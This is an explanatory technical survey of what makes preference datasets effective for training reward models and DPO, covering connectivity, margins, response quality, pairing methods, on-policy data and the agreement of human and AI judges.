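A reward model can learn one dataset well and still judge responses to other kinds of prompts badly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar) explains this through the score gaps in the test pairs (their margins) and how well the training comparisons determine those gaps (the training set's connectivity).

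Large margins make a test easier. If one response is 2 points better than another, a reward model can misjudge the gap by 1.5 points and still put them in the right order, but the same error can reverse the order when the true gap is only 0.5 points.

Suppose one prompt has four responses, A, B, C and D. We can graph the comparisons by making each response a dot and drawing a line between any two that a judge has compared. If the training set compares only A with B and C with D, the graph has two unconnected pieces. We could then add 5 points to the scores of both C and D without changing the score difference within either compared pair. The data therefore can't show whether C is better than A, however many times judges repeat the two comparisons.

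Adding a comparison between B and C joins the pieces into a chain. The gap between A and D can then be estimated by adding three smaller gaps, but their errors add up too. If judges compare all six possible pairs, they measure every gap directly.

The formal definition covers any kind of reward model:

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta_f - \Delta_g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta_f - \Delta_g)^2\big]}$$

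Here $f$ and $g$ are any two sets of scores that the reward model could learn, and $\Delta_f$ and $\Delta_g$ are the gaps they give for the same pair. The top of the fraction measures how much these gaps differ on the training pairs, and the bottom measures how much they differ on the test pairs. Connectivity, $\lambda$, is the lowest value this ratio can take (written inf). If it is near zero, two reward models could give almost the same gaps on the training pairs but different gaps on the test pairs, so we can't tell from the training data which model is right.

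For the four responses, the values are as follows if the training set contains each listed comparison equally often and the test covers all six pairs equally:

| Comparisons in the training set | Connectivity |
|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | 0 |
| A–B, B–C and C–D | 0.29 |
| All six pairs | 1 |

In a real preference dataset, two prompts almost never share a response, so no lines in the graph join them. Instead, the links come from features that the reward model detects in many responses, such as politeness or correct code. A feature that never differs between the two responses in any training pair acts like a missing line. This is more likely to happen when the range of prompts is narrow.

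Pukdee and colleagues combine margin and connectivity in a guarantee about the reward model's accuracy. For any chosen gap size, the accuracy is, with high probability, at least the share of test pairs whose true gap is that large, minus an error term. The error term shrinks as the number of training pairs grows, doubles if connectivity is halved, and falls to a quarter if the chosen gap is doubled.

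Suppose 90% of the test pairs have a true gap of at least 1, and 60% have a gap of at least 2. If the error term for a gap of 1 is 20 percentage points, the guaranteed accuracy is 70%. For a gap of 2, the error term falls to 5 points, but the guarantee is 55% because fewer pairs qualify. The higher guarantee, 70%, is the one that counts. With half the connectivity, the error terms double and both guarantees fall to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

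The guarantee is a minimum, so actual accuracy can be much higher. It also assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and it contains an unspecified constant. Nobody can use it to calculate how well a reward model trained on HH-RLHF will do on another dataset, but it explains why more pairs are not always enough.

Simulations with 16 artificial items supported the general idea. When nearly all the rejected responses were very bad, or nearly all were very good, connectivity dropped close to zero and accuracy was poor. But high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, and deliberately raising connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

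For their test on real data, the researchers used 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They kept Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fixed and trained only a final layer that turned its internal representation of a response into a score. A strong reward model from the Skywork team had relabeled the UltraFeedback test pairs, so accuracy on those pairs means agreement with that model, not with GPT-4's original judgments.

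| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (ten-thousandths) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The model trained on UltraFeedback was tested on the same kind of data, so comparing the other three datasets is more informative. A reward model trained on SHP's Reddit comments scored 4.4 points higher on UltraFeedback than one trained on HH-RLHF. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to subject matter, because HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety while UltraFeedback covers general requests. But about three quarters of HH-RLHF concerns helpfulness, so that description fits PKU-SafeRLHF better.

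Connectivity fits the results only roughly. PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but slightly higher accuracy, though that difference is small enough to be chance. The margins in the table are gaps in the trained reward models' scores, but the guarantee is about the true gaps in the test pairs, which are the same for all four models.

The connectivity values are also puzzling. By definition, a dataset has a connectivity of 1 with test data of exactly the same kind, but UltraFeedback's measured value was below 0.001, lower than SHP's. The measure depends on the single worst case among thousands of features, which is probably hard to estimate from 10,000 pairs. Four datasets and one test set are too few to show that connectivity can predict which dataset will work best.

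The accuracy figures are easier to interpret. With the same number of pairs and the same starting model, changing the training dataset changed accuracy by up to 8.2 points. The prompts are only one possible reason, since the four datasets also differ in their response models and judges. HH-RLHF might well have come first if the models had been tested on HH-RLHF pairs. Similarly, Shen and colleagues found that the best dataset depended on the category of *RewardBench*.

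SHP's good result may not carry over to language models either, since its successor, SHP-2, hardly raised the average score in Ivison and colleagues' comparison.

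## Does it matter which models wrote the responses?

Using stronger models to write the responses does not by itself make a preference dataset better. The way the responses are paired seems to matter more, at least for DPO.

The choice of response models affects how good the responses are, how much the two responses in a pair differ, and how close they are to what the model in training would write. These properties usually change together, which helps explain why researchers disagree about how much quality matters.

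### Strong, middling and weak models

UltraFeedback can be used to test the effect of response quality because its responses come from 17 models, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models. In 2024 Ivison and colleagues ranked these models by the average score GPT-4 gave their responses. GPT-4 itself came first with 4.50 out of 5, and Falcon-40B-Instruct came last with 2.57. They split the models into strong, middling and weak groups and built a binarized dataset from each group's responses.

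Ivison and colleagues then trained Tülu 2 13B with DPO on 10,000 prompts from each group. Its average score was 57.3 with the strong models' responses, 58.1 with the middling models' and 57.5 with the weak models', compared with 56.8 before training. They concluded that GPT-4's choices between responses mattered more than the strength of the models that wrote them.

The evidence on this question is weak. No run gained more than 1.3 points, so even a real effect of quality would have been hard to detect. Stronger models improved both the chosen and the rejected responses, which may have made them more alike. GPT-3.5 averaged 4.48, almost the same as GPT-4, so their answers may be similar in quality.

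### Changing one response at a time

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the chosen and rejected responses separately and concluded that the quality of the chosen response matters most. For each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, they collected responses from two versions of UltraFeedback and from Mistral models, scored them with a reward model, and kept five, ranging from best to worst. They started training from the Tülu 3 8B SFT model, and each result below is the average of three runs.

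| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | MMLU | IFEval | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the SFT model) | – | 12.7 | 46.8 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 76.8 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 58.7 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 79.0 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 59.4 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 80.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 58.6 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 80.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 79.5 |
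| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 58.0 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 79.3 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while worsening the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9 points. Pan and colleagues see no steady trend as the rejected response gets worse, but three of the five benchmarks in the table improve at every step. This pattern did not appear on a much smaller set of prompts from Open Assistant.

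Improving the chosen response also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected one, so the researchers ran another experiment to separate the two effects. When they held the gap roughly constant, improving the chosen responses still added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses the same added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

Their explanation rests on a formula for the model that DPO would produce if training worked perfectly. Let $\pi_c$ be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and $\pi_r$ the distribution of rejected ones. If the two are independent, then

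$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

DPO therefore makes a response more likely if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. If the chosen responses never contain gibberish, the fraction for gibberish is zero no matter how much of it the rejected responses contain, so Pan and colleagues expect the quality of the rejected responses to matter less.

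If the rejected responses come from the reference model and $\beta$ is 1, $\pi_r$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and the trained model learns to imitate the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO is close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses when $\beta$ is small and the model being trained keeps generating new rejected responses. In their test on UltraFeedback prompts, this kind of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, and supervised fine-tuning scored 35.8. The two were within a point on the other four benchmarks.

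In general, though, the formula allows a model to become better than the chosen responses. Suppose 40% of the chosen responses are good, 10% of the rejected ones are good, and the reference model gives a good response 40% of the time. Good responses are then four times as common among the chosen as among the rejected, and bad ones are two thirds as common. With $\beta$ at 1, the weights are 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for good responses and 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 for bad ones. The trained model would give a good response 1.6 / (1.6 + 0.4) = 80% of the time, twice the rate among the chosen responses.

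### Learning from the difference

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, which they call the delta, even if the model could write a better response than either. They found that models can improve in this way in practice.

In their simplest experiment, the researchers counted bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct normally used 5.9 per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. But when they used DPO with three-heading responses as chosen and two-heading responses as rejected, the model produced 81.1 headings per response and made nearly every word a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the number to 1.1, and pairing responses with equal numbers of headings kept it close to the original, at 6.1.

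The model had learned to add headings and went far beyond any example it had seen. This also limits another of Pan and colleagues' results, a proof that DPO can't make a good response more likely if the dataset doesn't contain it. The proof holds only if the probability of each response can change separately. In a real language model, training on one response also changes the probabilities of similar responses.

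Geng and colleagues then tested the idea on a full preference dataset. They kept the 271,000 prompts of the Tülu 3 mixture but replaced all the responses. Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct wrote every chosen response, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct wrote every rejected one. They assumed that the larger model's response was better instead of using a judge. GPT-4o's judgments matched this assumption for 80.5% of the pairs.

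The new data raised the Tülu 3 8B SFT model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 mixture, which used responses from much stronger models and GPT-4o as judge, raised the same model's average to 63.0. GPT-4o rated the chosen responses 3.98 out of 5 on average in the new data and 4.44 in the original mixture.

To find out how large the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses has to be, the researchers built 21 datasets, one for every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the average gap in GPT-4o's scores grew to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. The quality of the chosen responses mattered when the model that wrote them was much weaker than the one being trained. Once the two models were about equally good, using a stronger model to write the chosen responses brought little further gain.

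Training on two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. In both, the chosen responses came from the largest Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, and the rejected ones came from the versions with 32 or 14 billion. During training, the model became less likely to produce either the chosen or the rejected responses. Geng and colleagues suggest that this was especially harmful because both kinds of response were much better than what the model could write, so it was learning to avoid good answers. Something similar may have held back the strong group in the UltraFeedback test.

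They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple linear classifier. It learns to prefer the labels of one teacher to those of a weaker one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the weaker teacher match the ideal classifier, with 1 for a perfect match. With enough dimensions and a suitable length of training, the student will very probably improve if

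$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 N$$

Here $N$ measures how much the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's existing errors. In high dimensions, unrelated errors rarely point in the same direction, so $N$ is usually small. The left side depends on the gap between the teachers, not on how good either one is. It also shrinks as $\alpha_0$ approaches 1, so a better student has less to gain from the same gap.

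### Can these findings be reconciled?

Part of the disagreement comes from the benchmarks. The largest effects Pan and colleagues found were on AlpacaEval 2, which makes up only an eighteenth of Ivison and colleagues' average. A gain of 10.7 points there would raise that average by 0.6. The effect on TruthfulQA would have been easier to see, because that benchmark makes up a sixth of the average.

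The starting model may also matter. Many UltraFeedback responses were probably about as good as Tülu 2 13B's own, so better ones may have added little. The weaker UltraFeedback responses are more likely to fall below the level of the newer Tülu 3 8B. Geng and colleagues found that quality still matters for responses below the starting model's level.

This can't explain why Pan and colleagues disagree with Geng and colleagues, since both teams started from the same SFT model. However, Pan and colleagues picked the best response to each prompt with a reward model, which may favor the same kinds of responses as AlpacaEval's judge. Geng and colleagues took all the chosen responses in a dataset from one model and averaged scores over 11 benchmarks. The gaps in Pan and colleagues' pairs may also have been so large already that widening them did little. This is hard to check because the two teams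 measured gaps on different scales.

A preference pair probably needs a clear difference in quality and a chosen response that isn't much worse than those of the model being trained. Beyond that, improving the chosen response helps mainly on tests of open-ended answers.

### Similar responses and small margins

Two responses can differ in wording, in quality or in both. Shen and colleagues measured differences in wording. They used a small language model to turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the two lists in each pair. HH-RLHF, whose responses all come from one family of models, had many more near-identical pairs than UltraFeedback.

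Their next experiment offers little evidence that this explains HH-RLHF's weaker results. They trained reward models on pairs with a similarity below 0.8 and compared them with reward models trained on the same number of random pairs. The dissimilar pairs often improved held-out accuracy for the smallest reward model, which had 350 million parameters, but made little difference for those with a billion or more.

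One explanation is that larger reward models can detect subtle differences that this measure misses. Similarity in meaning is also a poor guide to quality, because two solutions to a mathematics problem can be almost identical except that one has the wrong answer.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues looked at quality instead in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), using the scores that come with UltraFeedback. In about half of its 61,000 binarized pairs, the chosen response scored less than one point higher than the rejected one. They divided the pairs into three groups by this margin and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The larger the margin, the better the model did on AlpacaEval 2.

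Small margins may do harm because DPO rewards only the difference in likelihood between the two responses. If the responses share most of their text, the model can increase this difference while making both less likely. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because it trains only on the chosen response. Pang and colleagues therefore used DPO on the pairs with larger margins, starting with the largest, and then fine-tuned on the chosen responses from the roughly 10% of pairs with the smallest margins.

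On AlpacaEval 2, this raised the length-corrected win rate from 9.4 with ordinary DPO to 14.4. But the win rate on Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended answers, fell from 20.4 to 16.6. The method also depends heavily on the cutoff. When the researchers moved about half of the pairs to supervised fine-tuning, the AlpacaEval 2 score dropped to 3.8, about the same as before preference training.

Pairs with a small score margin can contain good responses even when they make poor comparisons. *AIR* got better results from prompts whose responses had similar scores, which seems to favor small margins, but it selected prompts by the spread of scores across many models, not pairs by their margin.

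### Choosing better pairs for the same prompts

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, provide the best evidence that pairing matters. They kept UltraFeedback's prompts, had 30 newer open models respond to each one, and compared ways of picking two of the 30 responses. Their system works through the prompts in batches:

1. A reward model estimates the score of every response and how uncertain each estimate is.
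2. A selection method picks two responses to each prompt.
3. A language model acts as judge and scores both on UltraFeedback's four aspects. The one with the higher average becomes the chosen response.
4. The reward model trains on the new pairs before the next batch.

The uncertainty comes from using several small networks that score each response separately. If they disagree, the estimate is uncertain.

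The researchers designed two selection methods around the delta learning idea. The simpler one, DeltaUCB, picks the two responses that could plausibly differ most. For responses $i$ and $j$ with estimated scores $r$ and uncertainties $u$, it looks for the largest value of

$$(r_i + k u_i) - (r_j - k u_j)$$

where $k$ sets how much weight uncertainty gets. Suppose $k$ is 1 and three responses have estimated scores of 3.0, 2.5 and 0, with uncertainties of 0.2, 1.5 and 0.2. The first and third could differ by 3.4, but the second and third could differ by 4.2, so DeltaUCB sends the second and third to the judge.

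The other method, Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS), draws random scores that are consistent with the estimates. It picks the highest-scoring response in one draw and the lowest-scoring in another. It also tends to find large gaps, but the randomness adds more variety.

Melikidze and colleagues trained the Tülu 3 8B SFT model with DPO on each dataset and averaged its gains on four benchmarks. They also trained separate reward models from the same starting model and tested them on *RewardBench 2*. The table shows gains in percentage points. They estimate that differences smaller than 0.8 points for DPO or 2 points for reward models could be due to chance.

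| Selection method | Gain after DPO | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | 3.7 | 29.5 |
| UltraFeedback's method, new responses | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Two random responses | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Two responses likely to be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Judge's best and worst of all 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |

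The first two rows show that replacing UltraFeedback's 2023 responses with those of newer models did not change the average when the team still paired them in UltraFeedback's way. DRTS and DeltaUCB, using the same new responses, more than tripled the gain. The original labels came from a different judge, so the first two rows differ in more than their responses, but the other rows don't have this problem.

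Pairing two responses that were both likely to be among the best worked worse than picking responses at random. The chosen responses in these pairs were high quality but only slightly better than the rejected ones, so high-quality chosen responses are not enough on their own.

AlpacaEval 2 accounts for about half of DRTS's average gain, and TruthfulQA for more than a quarter. The improvement over the original pairs was much smaller in grade-school mathematics (5.5 points instead of 3.9) and on IFEval (5.0 instead of 2.5).

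The pairs from two Qwen models gave the best DPO result but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of variety. Since one model always wrote the chosen response and the other always wrote the rejected one, a reward model could learn to distinguish the two models without learning much about quality. UltraFeedback's makers tried to avoid this by including several sizes of the same model. The Qwen pairs also did much worse with two other training methods, while DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best.

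Good pairing also reduces the number of labels needed. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave a better language model than 60,000 pairs selected at random or by UltraFeedback's method. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the original dataset. These methods don't reduce computing, because all 30 models still have to respond to every prompt.

The new pairs also gave better results than the original pairs after DPO when the prompts came from the Tülu 3 mixture or Skywork-80K. For reward models, however, Skywork's original pairs, which were selected specifically for training such models, remained better than the new ones.

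### When a model's own responses work better

DPO can also use on-policy data, but this requires generating and labeling new responses. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* that this is worth the extra work for some models but not others.

They compared UltraFeedback's responses with each model's own responses to the same prompts. The same small preference model, PairRM, labeled both sets. Each model went through two rounds of DPO, with either kind of data in each round. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

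| Training data | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B (SFT) | Phi-2 2.7B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Own responses | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| UltraFeedback, then UltraFeedback | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| UltraFeedback, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| Own, then UltraFeedback | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 |
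| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 |

In the first round, Llama 3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback's, while Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own. After a round on UltraFeedback, however, Zephyr also did much better with its own responses. The two smallest models did better with UltraFeedback throughout, though some of the differences were very small.

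Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. A weak model rarely writes a good response, so it first needs varied examples from elsewhere. Once it can write good responses, it gains more from high-quality ones, including its own.

To test this, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama 3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, the Llama 3 responses added 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 from UltraFeedback. After a round on UltraFeedback, the Llama 3 responses added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 from more UltraFeedback data. Variety may not fully explain why UltraFeedback did better in the first round. Its responses came from 17 models, so they probably also differ more in quality than two responses from Llama 3, and those larger gaps could have helped.

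Zephyr's own responses did even better in that second round, adding 12.5 points. Llama 3 probably still wrote slightly better responses, since it scored 24.6 on the benchmark and Zephyr had reached only 20.8. Using responses close to those of the model being trained therefore seems to have some benefit apart from their quality.

The researchers also propose a test for deciding which data to use. The model responds to the dataset's prompts, and a judge compares its responses with the dataset's. If the model's responses win more than half the time, the developer should train on them. Before any preference training, Llama 3's responses won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%.

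Including a fifth model, Pythia 6.9B, the experiments covered 15 starting points, and the test identified the better data for 14 of them. All the evidence comes from one benchmark, but the test takes few resources to run. UltraFeedback's responses date from 2023, so the stronger a new model is, the more likely it is to do better when trained on its own responses instead.

A developer can also mix on-policy and off-policy data. Pan and colleagues made 10% of their data on-policy by adding rejected responses from the model being trained. The model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, though its TruthfulQA score fell by 1.9 points. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain. When the chosen responses were low-quality, adding the same 10% raised the AlpacaEval 2 score only from 25.8 to 27.7.

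## Does it matter who or what judged the responses?

Models trained on a strong language model's labels are about as good as models trained on people's labels for the same pairs. People disagree with one another so often that a good language model matches their labels about as well as another person would. But most kinds of judge prefer longer responses, and training can strengthen that preference.

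### What each kind of judge costs

OpenAI's trained labelers were probably the most expensive judges behind the main datasets. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports thousands of hours of labeling and a lot of researcher time. Google researchers estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) quotes about $0.67 for a human label. Its method, which scores a response by its similarity to a reference answer from GPT-4o, costs about half a cent per sample.

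| Judge | Example | Cost | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, paid labelers | TL;DR | Highest | Slow, and still disagree on more than a quarter of pairs |
| Crowdworkers with little guidance | HH-RLHF | High | Rarely check facts |
| Volunteers | Chatbot Arena | Low per vote | Follow their own standards and may favor toxic answers |
| Reddit votes | SHP | Almost nothing | Favor early comments |
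| Large language model | UltraFeedback | Low | Sensitive to length and to the order of the responses |
| Reward model | Much of the Skywork collection | Lowest | Inherits the biases of the labels it learned from |

Newer datasets often mix human and language-model judges. For the Skywork collection, Liu and colleagues gave several language models almost the same written guidelines as their human annotators, along with up to eight similar labeled pairs.

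### How often judges agree

The agreement rates for the three main datasets are hard to compare because OpenAI, Anthropic and the UltraFeedback team measured agreement between different people and counted ties differently. Guessing would give 50% agreement for OpenAI and Anthropic, which left ties out, but 33% for UltraFeedback, which included them. The last column below corrects roughly for this difference in chance agreement, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

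| Dataset | Who is compared | Agreement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Labelers with OpenAI researchers | 73% | 0.46 |
| TL;DR | Labelers with one another | 72% | 0.44 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers with Anthropic researchers | About 63% | 0.26 |
| UltraFeedback and three test sets | GPT-4 with individual students | 59.7% | 0.40 |
| UltraFeedback and three test sets | Students with one another | 56.1% | 0.34 |

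The TL;DR paper's best-known figure is that labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, but it covers only pairs of summaries from one model. On those pairs, the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% to 85%, depending on the difficulty of the pair and the skill of the labeler. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one label per pair because it wanted as many pairs as possible. Some of the disagreement probably came from details that one person had missed, since researchers agreed about 95% of the time on pairs they had discussed.

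HH-RLHF's low figure fits Anthropic's decision to give workers little guidance. That figure comes from only about 320 comparisons, though, and Bai and colleagues suspect that this sample was unusually hard. Their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained on the crowdworkers' labels. A model trained on many people's labels can average out some of their individual mistakes.

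For UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs, only 100 of which came from UltraFeedback itself. GPT-4 agreed with the students' majority vote 68.6% of the time. Each student agreed with the majority of the other judges, including GPT-4, 60% to 63% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the other judges more often than a typical student did.

GPT-4 did worse on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and coding, where it declared fewer ties than the students did. An expert worked out the correct answers, which were closer to the students' verdicts than to GPT-4's.

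The Google researchers tested PaLM 2, a language model from 2023, against the original human labels. With the best instructions they found, the largest version matched 78% of the labels in TL;DR, 69% in the helpful part of HH-RLHF and 72% in the harmless part. The TL;DR figure covers only pairs on which the human labeler was confident, so it is not directly comparable with the 72% agreement between labelers. With brief instructions, asking PaLM 2 to explain its reasoning first raised agreement by just over a percentage point on each task. With detailed instructions, asking for reasoning helped consistently only on TL;DR. Showing PaLM 2 labeled examples helped only on the harmless task, and eight examples cut its agreement on TL;DR to about 70%.

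### How often people agree with themselves

Two people may score a response differently because their tastes differ, but taste is a less likely explanation when one person gives the same response two very different scores. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such cases in PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, where they rated how harmful a prompt was. Both datasets use 100-point scales.

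The researchers found pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20% of the pairs were inconsistent, compared with 36% in PluriHarms. The typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, so the overall rate of 20% is probably low because a few consistent people scored many similar items.

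The PluriHarms figure includes some prompts that differ in harmfulness. On prompts that meant the same thing, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent cases involved exactly the same prompt and response. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the annotator probably had no real preference. Another 14 involved questions that people could reasonably judge in more than one way, such as whether a neutral answer about a celebrity was balanced or evasive.

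The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts as less harmful than the more consistent half did, by 13 points on average, so these errors did not cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers did not train a model on the filtered data, so it is unclear how much the filtering would affect a trained model.

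The results may not apply to TL;DR or HH-RLHF either. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two responses is often easier than placing one on a 100-point scale. They also point out that the most widely used datasets rarely show the same item to the same person twice, so this kind of inconsistency can't be measured in them.

Language models can be inconsistent too. Cui and colleagues gave GPT-4 all four responses at once partly because its scores varied from one run to the next.

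### The same pairs with different judges

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* provides the cleanest test of the judge. The researchers kept the TL;DR and HH-RLHF pairs but added a second set of labels from the largest PaLM 2 model. They trained one reward model on each set of labels, used each reward model to train the same small language model with reinforcement learning, and had people judge the results.

| Task and measure | SFT model | Human labels | PaLM 2 labels |
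|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the SFT model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful chat: preferred to the SFT model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless chat: responses rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The differences on the first two tasks are small enough to be due to chance. In direct comparisons, people preferred the model trained on PaLM 2's labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful chat.

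On the harmless task, PaLM 2's labels were clearly better. One possible reason is that HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had little guidance on what counted as harmful, so their labels may have followed many different standards. PaLM 2 also gave probabilities, such as 60% to 40%, while each human label was a single choice. Some of its advantage may come from that extra information.

Using a much weaker judge made the trained summarizer only slightly worse. The smallest PaLM 2 model matched only 62.7% of the human labels on TL;DR, but people preferred the summarizer trained on its labels to the SFT model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the largest judge. In a separate test of two sets of AI labels, the set that matched human labels more closely produced a significantly better model. Better labels seem to help, but the trained model improves by less than the agreement rate would suggest. Combining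 human and AI labels gave no improvement over human labels alone.

Ivison and colleagues' 2024 comparison of GPT-4 and human labels in AlpacaFarm is weaker evidence. The model trained on the GPT-4 labels averaged 56.9 on the benchmarks, and the one trained on the human labels averaged 56.2. But the GPT-4 version had twice as many pairs, and the SFT model scored 56.8 before training on either, so we can't tell from these scores which judge was better.

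*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) relabeled UltraFeedback's responses with a different judge. The new judge combines a reward model with checks of whether a response is correct, and one version runs on open models of only 7 and 8 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on the new labels consistently beat the same model trained on the original GPT-4 labels. However, the new pairs always used the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one, instead of a random lower-scoring response, so they may have had larger gaps in quality, which help DPO regardless of the judge.

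These tests suggest that GPT-4's labels explain little of UltraFeedback's lead over HH-RLHF. When a language model relabeled HH-RLHF's helpful pairs, the model trained on them was about as good as before. Nectar's weaker results, despite its GPT-4 labels, also suggest this.

### One overall score or several separate ones

A judge who gives a single score has to decide how much a factual error matters compared with a missing detail. Judges may weigh these differently from one another, and the same judge may be inconsistent across prompts. When judges score each aspect separately, the dataset's makers decide how to weigh them, usually by taking a plain average. For HelpSteer, Ivison and colleagues averaged the human annotators' scores for every aspect except verbosity, so length did not directly raise a response's overall score.

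Averaging can also reduce random error. If four scores had independent errors of the same typical size, the error in their average would be half as large. The real benefit is probably smaller, because a judge who is impressed by a response may score it too highly on all four aspects.

The measured effect on UltraFeedback is small. In the fourteen-dataset comparison, averaged aspect scores beat overall scores by only 0.7 points (61.0 against 60.3). Cui and colleagues trained reward models on each version of UltraFeedback, mixed with three human-labeled datasets, and tested them on four sets of human preferences:

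| Test set | Overall scores | Averaged aspect scores |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpful part | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| TL;DR | 73.0% | 74.0% |
| SHP | 73.6% | 73.7% |
| WebGPT | 62.0% | 65.2% |

WebGPT consists of answers that an OpenAI model wrote with the help of a web search. It is the most informative of the four tests because the other three datasets were part of the training mixture, which could hide a difference between the two kinds of score. On WebGPT, the aspect scores lead by 3.2 points. But some of that lead may come from GPT-4 seeing the responses side by side, which it did only when it gave the aspect scores.

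### Labels from small models

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, tested judges hundreds of times smaller than the models used for UltraFeedback or Skywork's labels are likely to be. Their judges had 125 million or 500 million parameters. They trained each judge as a reward model on 30% of a dataset's labels and had it label the other 70%. They then trained a larger model on those new labels, giving each pair a weight based on the judge's confidence:

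$$C = 2\big(\sigma(r_c - r_r) - 0.5\big)$$

Here $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the judge's scores for the response it chose and the one it rejected. If the gap is 1.39, the judge gives its choice a probability of 0.80 and the pair gets a weight of 0.60. If the gap is 0.20, the probability is 0.55 and the weight is 0.10, so pairs with close scores have little effect on training.

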